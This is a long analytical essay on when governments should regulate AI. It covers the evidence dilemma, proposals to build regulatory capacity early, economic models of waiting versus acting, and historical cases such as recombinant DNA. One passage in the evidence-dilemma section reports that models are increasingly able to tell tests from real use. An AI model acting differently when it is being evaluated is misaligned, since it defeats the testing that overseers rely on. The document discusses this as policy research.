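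Whether an observatory is enough depends on the kind of harm. Near misses are useful when small failures precede and resemble large ones, as they often do in aviation. If the first serious failure of a very capable system were also the worst, the observatory would have little to report beforehand. The author accepts preventive rules where there is "a credible technical basis" for expecting failure. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the arguments that humans could lose control of advanced AI meet that standard.

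Ball and the engineer both want governments to watch the technology and react, and even Ng would have allowed the committees to meet. The remaining disagreement is much narrower, but it still includes how much watching is enough and who should pay for it.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller account of why there may be time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limits. A hospital, for example, may need years to change how it works after a better model appears. They present this gradual change as the median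 outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

They therefore recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal in its own right. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distrust policies based on the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe because there is no data comparable to an insurer's accident records to support the estimates. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay describe the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as on track, with work still to do.

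In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of this about jobs but argued that the risks of AI called for extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how much it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They argue that more extraordinary interventions need better justification.

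Their judgments on particular policies are fairly moderate:

| Policy | Their view |
|---|---|
| Transparency rules, audits, legal protection for safety researchers | In favour |
| Screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials | In favour, as resilience against any attacker |
| Security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids | In favour, with public investment |
| Voluntary testing before release | Acceptable if done well, because it gives defenders time |
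| Export controls on AI chips | A modest step on which reasonable people can differ |
| Licences for new models, bans on openly released ones | Against |

They reject the last group because they expect it to fail and to have serious drawbacks. Nuclear non-proliferation could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, that AI lacks, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government determined to stop the spread of AI would have to restrict more and more of what people may publish. They note that the American government once investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

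Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades because adoption is slow, but they do not extend this argument to misuse. A criminal can use a new model without waiting for any organisation to change its procedures. Some dangers may therefore arrive as soon as the capability does, even if the economic effects are gradual.

Resilience is also slow to build. Securing thousands of hospitals and water companies requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the authors admit the American government is bad at. Their approach is therefore hard to use as an argument for delay, because it shifts the early effort from AI developers to the rest of society.

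The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the timeline. It predicts that AI systems will start improving themselves within two to ten years, after which the speed limits of past technologies would no longer be a guide. Anyone who believes this will find resilience inadequate. If timelines are long, the more relevant weakness is that resilience assumes society will still be able to recover. That makes it better suited to a bad cyberattack than to a permanent loss of control, though Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence behind the fear of losing control is incoherent.

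### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of an assessment that governments requested at a summit in 2023, and more than a hundred experts contributed to it. It calls the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to interpret. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work or do harm if they act early, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may harm a society that has done nothing to prepare.

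The evidence dilemma clearly resembles Collingridge's, but it would exist even for a technology that stayed easy to change, because people could be hurt while researchers were still collecting data. It also includes a risk of acting early that Collingridge's statement of his dilemma leaves out, which is that a bad rule can become entrenched just as a technology can.

Evidence about AI risks is delayed partly because test results before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use, and models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. The pacing problem makes regulation harder still. Several governments had set thresholds for the computing power used in training to decide which models need extra safeguards. Developers then found that they could improve a model by using more computing power when it answers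 questions, which may make the thresholds less useful.

Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies, but they report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that produce evidence, such as safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These measures address the lack of evidence that causes the dilemma. Even a badly designed transparency rule will usually leave a government knowing a little more than before.

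Developers face a version of the same choice. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe. For some other risks, it recommends deferring work until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved, since the worry may prove unfounded. The paper expects developers to see these deferred risks coming in time to respond, provided that safety research speeds up in parallel. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it depends on having enough warning time, which is the point in dispute.

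Long timelines would only partly resolve the evidence dilemma, because what researchers learn from today's systems may not apply to the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on risks from future capabilities already comes largely from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock think that governments can escape much of the dilemma by preparing to regulate without yet regulating. Their argument has four assumptions:

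1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

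Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give governments information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details confidentially to a federal office. Independent auditors would check that companies followed their own plans. Employees who report a serious danger would have legal protection even if nobody had broken the law. To show how light such duties can be, Winter and Bullock cite a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped. They say it would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

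Other measures would equip the government to act. It would establish its AI testing centre in law, pay technical staff better, keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies and help companies protect their models from foreign spies. Agencies, instead of statutes, would define which models the rules cover, because agencies can revise a definition quickly. California's SB 1047, for example, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model whose base model apparently needed less than $6 million for its final training run. California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

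Winter and Bullock also think Congress should not override state AI laws before it has a replacement. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a federal ban on state rules would be hard to reverse and might leave the country without AI rules for years.

The "radical" part is that they would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount of money and political effort on such measures. They say that even a 5% chance of helping would justify this many times over. The same argument would justify nearly any proposal, since nearly any proposal has some small chance of helping with an event as large as the industrial revolution. It also has a small chance of making it worse. Skilled staff and political attention are limited whatever the budget, so governments still have to choose between the measures.

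Winter and Bullock answer several objections, including that a government with the tools to regulate will start to see problems that call for them. They concede some danger of this and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They add that most of their measures give an agency knowledge and staff but no power to forbid anything.

Events in 2026 make the distinction between testing and restricting AI models look less secure. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the American government asked OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners while it assessed what the model could do. It had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. These episodes show how easily testing and restriction can go together, but not that better testing leads to more restriction. A well-informed agency might have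 cleared the models sooner than an uninformed one.

Another objection is that delegation is less democratic, because the public and the legislature have less chance to influence rules that an agency can change quickly. Winter and Bullock accept this tension but reply that unprepared governments are more likely to panic. They have in mind a scenario in which the American government suddenly takes over AI development in a secret national project. Preparation probably does make that less likely, but a comparison with such an extreme case doesn't show that delegation is better than slower, more public lawmaking in ordinary years, which would be most years if the timeline is long.

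They take most seriously the objection that a government could use its new capacity against its opponents. They therefore leave wider emergency powers off their list, and they mention a dispute in which, as they see it, the Department of War punished Anthropic over a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Their main reply is that some capacities protect citizens without making it much easier to threaten them. Skill at safety testing is a plausible example.

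A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, raised a related difficulty. The reader pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission is not politically independent, so the president can remove its members at will. That makes it harder to build an expert and trusted staff. This matters more over longer timelines, because over thirty years an American agency would go through seven or eight presidential terms, and the officials who designed it would have no say over most of them.

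### Thirty years instead of ten

Winter and Bullock do not defend their ten-year assumption or hold to it strictly. At one point they speak of a transition over the next few years "or decades". Bullock uses fifteen years and says that the argument should persuade anyone who sees even a small chance of transformative AI. How much of the argument would still hold if the figure were thirty years?

The second assumption becomes stronger, because people know less about what AI will be like in thirty years than in ten. The third is unaffected. The fourth is still a reason not to wait until the technology has arrived, but it no longer shows that governments must start today, because the latest safe starting date is twenty years later. If everyone knew the date, the reasonable course would be to do very little until the 2040s.

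The argument survives because nobody knows when the risk will arrive. Someone whose best guess is thirty years may still see a one-in-ten chance that it arrives in the next ten, and the original argument applies in full to that chance. The argument is weaker than before because, in the other nine cases, money spent now competes with money spent later by people who can see the problem better. Ord's point about nearsightedness then counts against large early budgets, even where the stakes would justify the total spending.

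The measures also differ in how long they stay useful, and three of them would still make reasonable sense if the risk were thirty years away instead of ten. A law that protects whistleblowers costs little to keep and should still be useful in thirty years. So should a legal power to collect information, if an agency can update its definitions. Leaving room for state laws costs the federal government almost nothing, though companies may have to comply with several sets of rules.

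Members of a large staff of elite testers would leave or fall behind and have to be replaced several times before transformative AI arrived, and a legislature that saw no catastrophe for fifteen years would be tempted to cut the budget. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stalled. If progress were only slow, the measures would still be needed eventually, and the difficulty would be maintaining them until then.

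The obvious solution is to give the staff present work, such as testing whether current models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That would keep their skills up to date and give the public something for its money even if transformative AI never came. But it would also make the office a de facto regulator of today's AI, and companies would dispute its findings while politicians would want to use them. Another reader of Bullock observed that deciding when to use the capacity to act is separate from deciding to build it, and harder. An office doing this work would have to decide when to act every year.

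## Economic models of acting now or waiting

Economists have modeled how the best time to start a policy changes when people learn as they wait and cannot undo some of their choices. They developed these models for wild land and pollution, and several have recently applied them to AI.

### Option value

A government that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot get the valley back, so waiting preserves the choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that this irreversibility gives waiting a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Economists call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

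Two periods are enough to show how it works. Let b be the net gain from development in the first period and v the net gain in the second, which nobody learns until that period begins. E means the average over the possible outcomes. Leaving out discounting, the two plans are worth:

- Develop now: b + E[v]
- Wait, then develop only if v is positive: E[max(v, 0)]

The quasi-option value is E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0), the gain from choosing after learning v instead of before.

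Suppose b is 10, and v is either 50 or −40 with equal probability. Development now is worth 10 + 5 = 15, so ordinary analysis favours it. Waiting is worth half of 50, or 25. The quasi-option value is 25 − 5 = 20, but waiting beats development by only 10, because the government gives up the first-period gain. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes these figures. The 20 is the value of learning if the government preserves the valley, and the 10 is the net value of preserving it, which is closer to what investment theorists mean by option value.

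If the government learned nothing in the meantime, waiting would be worth 5 and it should develop at once. Anyone who wants to postpone AI regulation on these grounds has to show that the government will learn something useful while it waits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the result holds more widely than economists had thought, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

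### Harm that lasts and rules that last

AI technology and the laws that regulate it can both be hard to undo. The risk of being stuck with a harmful technology favours restricting AI until more is known, while the risk of being stuck with a bad law favours delaying regulation.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores two kinds of irreversibility, which bias it in opposite directions. If a government makes power companies install equipment to clean their emissions, the money can't be recovered even if the pollution later proves harmless. Ignoring this makes the analysis favour the policy too much. The analysis also leaves out the advantage of preventing permanent damage, which makes it favour the policy too little.

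Pindyck's later paper, *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), gives an example in which a policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year for a one-off cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment is expected to do $20 of harm a year, and the pollutant fades by 2% a year. In ten years people will learn whether the true harm is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy prevents an expected $2.5 billion of harm, so an analyst using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But the government would gain $87 million more on average by waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the harm is $30.

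The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. In this table, all amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Version of the example | Expected saving from waiting | Expected benefit lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| Pollutant fades by 1% a year | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost after ten years | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |

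In the third row, the worst outcome is worse, yet the case for waiting is surprisingly stronger. The average harm is still $20. If the news is bad, the government adopts the policy in year ten anyway, so waiting mainly matters when the news is good, because it then avoids a needless expense. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". It depends on the policy still being useful after the bad news. In his example, a delay adds only ten years of pollution. If the bad news about AI were a catastrophe, there might be nothing left to regulate, and the principle would not apply.

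The last row supports Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions. With these figures, the government should act now if it could later recover more than about 75% of the cost, and otherwise wait. An expiry date on an AI law would raise the recoverable share because companies would stop paying for compliance when the law lapsed, though they would not get back what they had already spent.

An expiry date also would not restore research that a rule had discouraged. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the example of nuclear reactors. By 1962 the American regulator accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the light water reactor came to dominate worldwide. Experts at the time did not think it was the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis fear a similar result if governments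 limit the size of AI models, because there is growing evidence that larger models may be easier to control.

The two irreversibilities can make it unclear whether to act now or wait. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a society that might want to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less on pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless. Pindyck summarises earlier work in which Kolstad found that faster learning calls for lower emissions at first if pollution control has no sunk costs. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning could call for either higher or lower emissions. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one, which gives some support for making early AI rules temporary too.

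### Inertia and the climate dispute

In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued in *Nature* that the world could keep carbon dioxide below a given ceiling more cheaply if emissions followed their usual path at first and fell faster later. Power stations last for decades, and it is cheaper to replace them when they wear out than to scrap them early. Better technology would also make later cuts cheaper, and discounting would reduce their present cost. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds warned that this was not a case for doing nothing, because somebody had to develop the better technology.

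Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade replied in the same journal the following year. In their model, the cost of an emissions cut depended on its speed as well as its size, and nobody yet knew how low the ceiling on atmospheric carbon dioxide would have to be. Under these assumptions, starting earlier was better, because a government that waited and then learned that the ceiling was low would have to rebuild its energy system in a hurry.

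The best time to start cutting emissions can depend on whether faster cuts cost more per unit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country must cut emissions by 60 units within 40 years, and the discount rate is 3%. If each unit costs the same whenever the country cuts it, the cheapest plan is to make all the cuts in the last year. Now suppose the cost in any year is the square of that year's cut. Cutting 1.5 units a year for 40 years has a present cost of about 54. Waiting 20 years and then cutting 3 units a year has a present cost of about 76, even though discounting favours the later start.

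Building a regulator involves some of this inertia. A government that needs 200 experienced testers cannot hire them in a month at any price, and an agency that grows tenfold in a year will probably make bad appointments. This is the economic version of Russell's reply that the right starting date depends on how long the work takes.

The comparison with climate change is imperfect because carbon dioxide accumulates, so each year of delay adds to the eventual harm. A danger from AI systems that nobody has built does not grow in the same way when a government delays opening a testing office. That delay is harmful only if the work is slow, the technology becomes harder to change, or the office would have learned something in the lost year.

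### Slow adoption of a technology that might be disastrous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, each sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. People learn about the danger over time, regardless of how much they use the technology.

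A sector should adopt when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

gain this year > μ × λ × η × (present value of lost output and lasting damage)

Here μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should adopt the technology. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting slowly and usually accelerating once people are fairly confident that the technology is not disastrous.

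In the main example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the adopting sectors could not switch back. The yearly damage would be one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Faster improvement should slow adoption because the potential damage also grows faster. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement favours more adoption.

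Under the same formula, a more distant danger calls for looser restrictions early on but keeps restrictions in place for longer. Suppose a disaster would take 40 years to arrive on average instead of 20, and the technology improves at the slower of the two rates. Adoption should then begin in about year 15 instead of year 18, because the immediate risk is lower. But it should finish in about year 51 instead of year 43, because each year without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety.

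The assumption that a disaster could strike in any year is difficult for someone with long timelines. In the original example, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability that the technology is dangerous from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. But if the danger comes only from systems much more capable than today's, the years before those systems exist provide hardly any evidence of safety. People might adopt the technology widely because no disaster had happened, even though the systems that could cause one did not yet exist.

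Acemoglu and Lensman also found that companies adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A different tax for each sector would correct this, but a government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler rule, substantive but narrow, would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people were more confident that it was safe. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if regulation or something else could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best.

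### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gets a different answer by assuming that people discover harm by using AI. The model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption, and with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

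Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, society should adopt AI if μ is below 25%. If adoption is reversible and people learn by use, it should adopt AI in full whenever

μ < (1 + 0.9) × b / (d + 0.9 × b)

which comes to about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, society expects to lose in the first period and accepts the loss in order to find out.

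If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning should lead people who start out optimistic to hold back a little and people who start out pessimistic to try some of the technology. With a 20% chance of harm, society should at first adopt AI in about 69% of the economy, whereas without learning it would have adopted it everywhere. With a 27% chance, it should adopt it in about 45%, instead of nowhere.

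Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes this as reversing the precautionary argument. The reversal applies best to harms that depend on how people behave. A laboratory test cannot show whether students will lose motivation when AI writes their essays, or whether they will learn more from it over several years.

Learning by use, like Collingridge's trial and error, helps less with a catastrophe or with systems very unlike today's. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a different kind of AI. In his model, evidence of harm also appears without anyone looking for it. In practice, somebody has to collect reports of harm and work out what caused it, so learning by use is a reason to build some regulatory capacity.

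Trials let regulators learn about an algorithm's risks without exposing everyone to them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They found that a tax on expected harm would not achieve the best outcome, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

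### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a more recent model in which people learn about a technology both when a company expands it and as time passes. Expansion cannot be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks, either because it gains more than its share from success or because it doesn't bear all the harm.

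Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns. To set the cap, the regulator works out the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology, using only what it knows. It then lets the company go more slowly but no faster. They proved that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company's private knowledge and however strong its taste for risk. A company that stays below the cap does so because it sees value in waiting for news, and society also gains from that caution.

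They also proved, for a technology with a finite number of possible scales, that among policies with such a guarantee, this is the only one a government would not later have reason to replace. That matters if the danger is distant, because a promise to impose strict limits in twenty years is of little use if the government at that time would rather not keep it.

A speed limit is compatible with long timelines, since the cap could be far above anything companies now build. But the regulator has to measure how far a technology has expanded, and its cap can only be as good as its information. In an extension of the model, slower expansion also gives people time to build institutions and do safety research. The extension assumes that harms are harder to reduce once the technology is large, which is effectively entrenchment.

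### Short races and long ones

Competition may make developers careless. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) cites Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to study this with models. In its model, two developers race through W rounds of work. In each round, the faster one gets a larger share of a benefit b, and the first to finish wins a large prize B. Careful developers give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1. Careless ones move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

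A race is short when the prize divided by the number of rounds is much larger than the benefit from each round. With a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 per round, a race of 100 rounds is very short, because the prize is worth 100 per round. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care mostly about their current products.

In a short race, two careful developers each expect B/2W per round. Two careless ones each expect (1 − p) × s times as much, so developers as a group do better by being careful when p is above 1 − 1/s. But carelessness is especially profitable against a careful rival, so developers settle on being careful only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If careless developers are one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers in the race take risks that make them all worse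 off, so regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation prevents them from taking risks that benefit them on average. Above 78%, they are careful without it. With more than two teams, regulation helps over a wider range of p.

In a long race, careful developers usually win without help from a regulator. The remaining conflict is that when the risk is low, developers are too cautious for their collective good. Heavier monitoring can then reduce their welfare.

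This seems reassuring for anyone who thinks transformative AI is far away, but there are two large reservations. First, "welfare" in the model means the average payoff of the developers. An extension spreads the setback among the participants in the race but still leaves out harm to everyone else. Including the public would justify regulation over a wider range of conditions. Second, developers respond to how long they believe the race will be. If companies expect to finish in five years, they will probably cut corners as though the race were short, even if they are wrong by decades.

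Han, Santos and colleagues, in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, considered how to regulate without knowing the risk. In their model, penalising every careless developer stifled useful work when speed was worth the risk. It worked better to let developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge and to penalise only those who broke it. A government could try this early with little downside, though a reckless developer could refuse to sign.

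### A worked illustration

None of these models directly compares building regulatory capacity with writing strict rules. The following invented figures do so in the simplest way.

- Capacity takes 6 years to build and costs 1 a year from the start.
- Strict rules work at once and cost 20 a year.
- If AI arrives and the country is unprepared, it loses 1,000. Either measure, once working, prevents the whole loss.
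- The discount rate is 3%, and the government pays at the start of each year until AI arrives.

The present value of a sum x in year t is x / 1.03^t. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including any loss.

| Plan | AI arrives in year 30 | AI arrives in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 412 | 863 |
| Strict rules from now | 404 | 94 |
| Capacity from now | 20 | 867, because it is not ready in time |
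| Capacity from year 24 | 2.7 | 863, because work has not begun |

If everyone knows that AI will arrive in year 30, imposing strict rules now is barely better than doing nothing. Capacity costs far less, but it is still best to wait until year 24 to start building it. If AI will arrive in year 5, strict rules are well worth their cost and capacity is useless. A distant arrival date is therefore, by itself, a reason to delay even cheap measures.

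The answer can change if the government might get less than six years' warning. Starting to build capacity now costs about 17.4 more than starting in year 24, but waiting risks a loss with a present value of 412. So even if the technology arrives in year 30, starting now is better once the chance of too little warning is above 17.4/412, or about 4%. A longer lead time strengthens the case for starting early, mainly because more warnings would come too late.

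This assumes that the government could not introduce effective emergency rules in time. If it could do so with two years' warning, the rules would have a present cost of about 17, less than the 20 for capacity from now on. Waiting would then be better, provided two years' warning was certain. Whether a government could act that fast depends on how quickly governments make rules in practice, and whether officials with no experience of AI could write good ones.

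Uncertainty about the date is an even stronger reason to start now. Postponing capacity for one year saves the government 1, and the government loses by waiting only if AI arrives in year 6, when capacity started now would just have been ready. That loss is worth about 837 today, so a chance of roughly one in 840 that AI arrives that year justifies starting now. A government whose best guess is thirty years could easily believe the chance is at least that high. If it were certain that AI would not arrive before year 10, it could wait until year 4.

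A chance of very early arrival can also justify strict rules, but it has to be much larger. Five years of strict rules would cost 94 and be worthwhile if the chance of arrival in year 5 were above about 11%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% should build capacity now and adopt strict rules later.

Entrenchment and practice can also favour an early start. Entrenchment alone would do so only if it made capacity more than seven times as expensive in year 24 as it is today. A much smaller effect from practice would be enough. If an office with thirty years' experience prevented the whole loss and a new one prevented 95% of it, the experience would be worth about 21, more than its extra cost, provided it did not go out of date.

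### Capacity that prevents less or goes out of date

The illustration favors building capacity because it assumes that a small, cheap office prevents the entire loss and stays useful for decades without extra spending. This table shows how the 4% threshold changes under other assumptions, with arrival still in year 30.

| Assumption | Chance of too little warning that justifies starting now |
|---|---|
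| Original figures | 4% |
| Capacity prevents half the loss | 8.5% |
| Capacity prevents a tenth of the loss | 42% |
| Capacity costs 3 a year after the first six years, to keep it up to date | 11% |
| It prevents half the loss and has the higher upkeep | 23% |
| No discounting | 2.4% |
| Discount rate of 7% | 9% |

The real chance could plausibly exceed 23%, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it does. If nobody acted on a testing office's findings, the office might prevent a tenth of the loss or less. The government would then need to be rather pessimistic about warnings for an early start to make sense on these grounds.

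The size of the loss matters as much. If the loss were 100 instead of 1,000, the original threshold would rise from 4% to 42%, and if it were 10,000, the threshold would be below 0.5%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from a technology that does not exist. The other quantities are easier to study because governments have built many agencies and received many warnings, both true and false.

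## Case histories of technologies regulated early and late

Economic models require assumptions about how much warning a government will get and how well an early measure will work. Past technologies offer some evidence on both. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson compared risks, mostly environmental, that industrial democracies had faced over about forty years, and asked why governments had managed some much better than others.

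### Parson's six types of risk

Parson explains each record by two sets of conditions. Knowledge conditions are good when people understand early enough what the harm is, what causes it and what would reduce it. Control conditions are good when a government has the skills, legal powers and political support to act. He describes three types of risk that governments have managed fairly well, listed first in the table, and three that they have found difficult.

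| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge conditions | Control conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Exhaust from new engines, factory waste | Good, because scientists already understand the pollutants | Disputed at first, easier as the pollution grows |
| Complex systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, airliners, power grids | Weak, because serious failures are rare and complicated | Strong, with skilled operators and wide agreement on strict safety |
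| Scientific research that might go catastrophically wrong | Gene splicing, altered flu viruses, particle colliders | Very weak | Very strong, because a few funders and researchers can pause the work |
| Newly discovered ways of causing harm | Smog, acid rain, loss of the ozone layer | Late and disputed | Weak, because the technology is already widespread |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Weak, because behaviour is hard to predict | Weak, because control has to reach millions of users |
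| Weakly defined technologies | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Weak, because one name covers many different risks | Weak, because rules miss their target or are easy to evade |

Governments can regulate a new technology well if it causes a familiar kind of harm. Parson writes that even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators still usually act late, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. But the argument for control gets easier to win as pollution grows and remedies get cheaper. Parson adds that this counts as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay, since late control doesn't help after a sudden collapse.

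Some AI risks are familiar in this sense, such as fraud, which works in much the same way when a chatbot writes the letters. An AI system that people could no longer control would be a new way of causing harm, and Parson found that a new mechanism of harm predicts delay and conflict better than a new technology does.

He put AI among the weakly defined technologies because the name covers a shifting collection of methods and uses that people discuss as one thing. A rule written for "AI" as a whole can restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research drew boundaries that researchers easily got around. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) adds that AI has fuzzy borders with other fields, which makes it hard to say what an AI regulator should have authority over. It also says that AI may transform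 those fields much as electricity did, and that it often works in ways even experts struggle to explain.

For the harder types of risk, Parson recommended that governments adopt some controls before they know the precise terms they want, and let technically competent agencies tighten or loosen them later. He admitted that this would shift some power from elected legislatures to experts.

### Frontier models and the problem of definition

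A frontier model is easier to define than "AI" was when Parson wrote. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. Regulators can identify these runs by the number of calculations they involve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists two thresholds of this kind, 10^25 calculations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in an executive order by President Biden. Under rules like these, the conditions for control begin to resemble those of nuclear power, where a few skilled organisations run a few large facilities.

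The resemblance may not last. Reasoning models pose a difficulty for thresholds based on training, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that "the model" may itself become an outdated idea if systems keep learning after release. It proposes regulating companies instead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) shows that a fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that the first model above 10^26 calculations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

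Capabilities also spread to models that anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best of these six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. A government that supervises only the leading companies therefore has roughly half a year before others have the same capabilities.

Parson's description thus fits frontier models rather badly while a few companies are training and testing them, and better once their abilities have spread. It probably fits well over long timelines, because nobody knows whether the systems of 2055 will come from giant training runs, and a legal definition based on such runs could be useless by then.

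### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's group at Stanford was working with a virus that causes tumours in animals and with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, nobody could say with confidence whether the altered organisms would endanger public health.

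In 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as making self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as combining self-copying DNA with DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses. The pause was to last until researchers had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

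Scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and partly lifted the pause. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that every experiment's design should include containment, and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them in December 1978. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the revised guidelines suggested shifting the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions.

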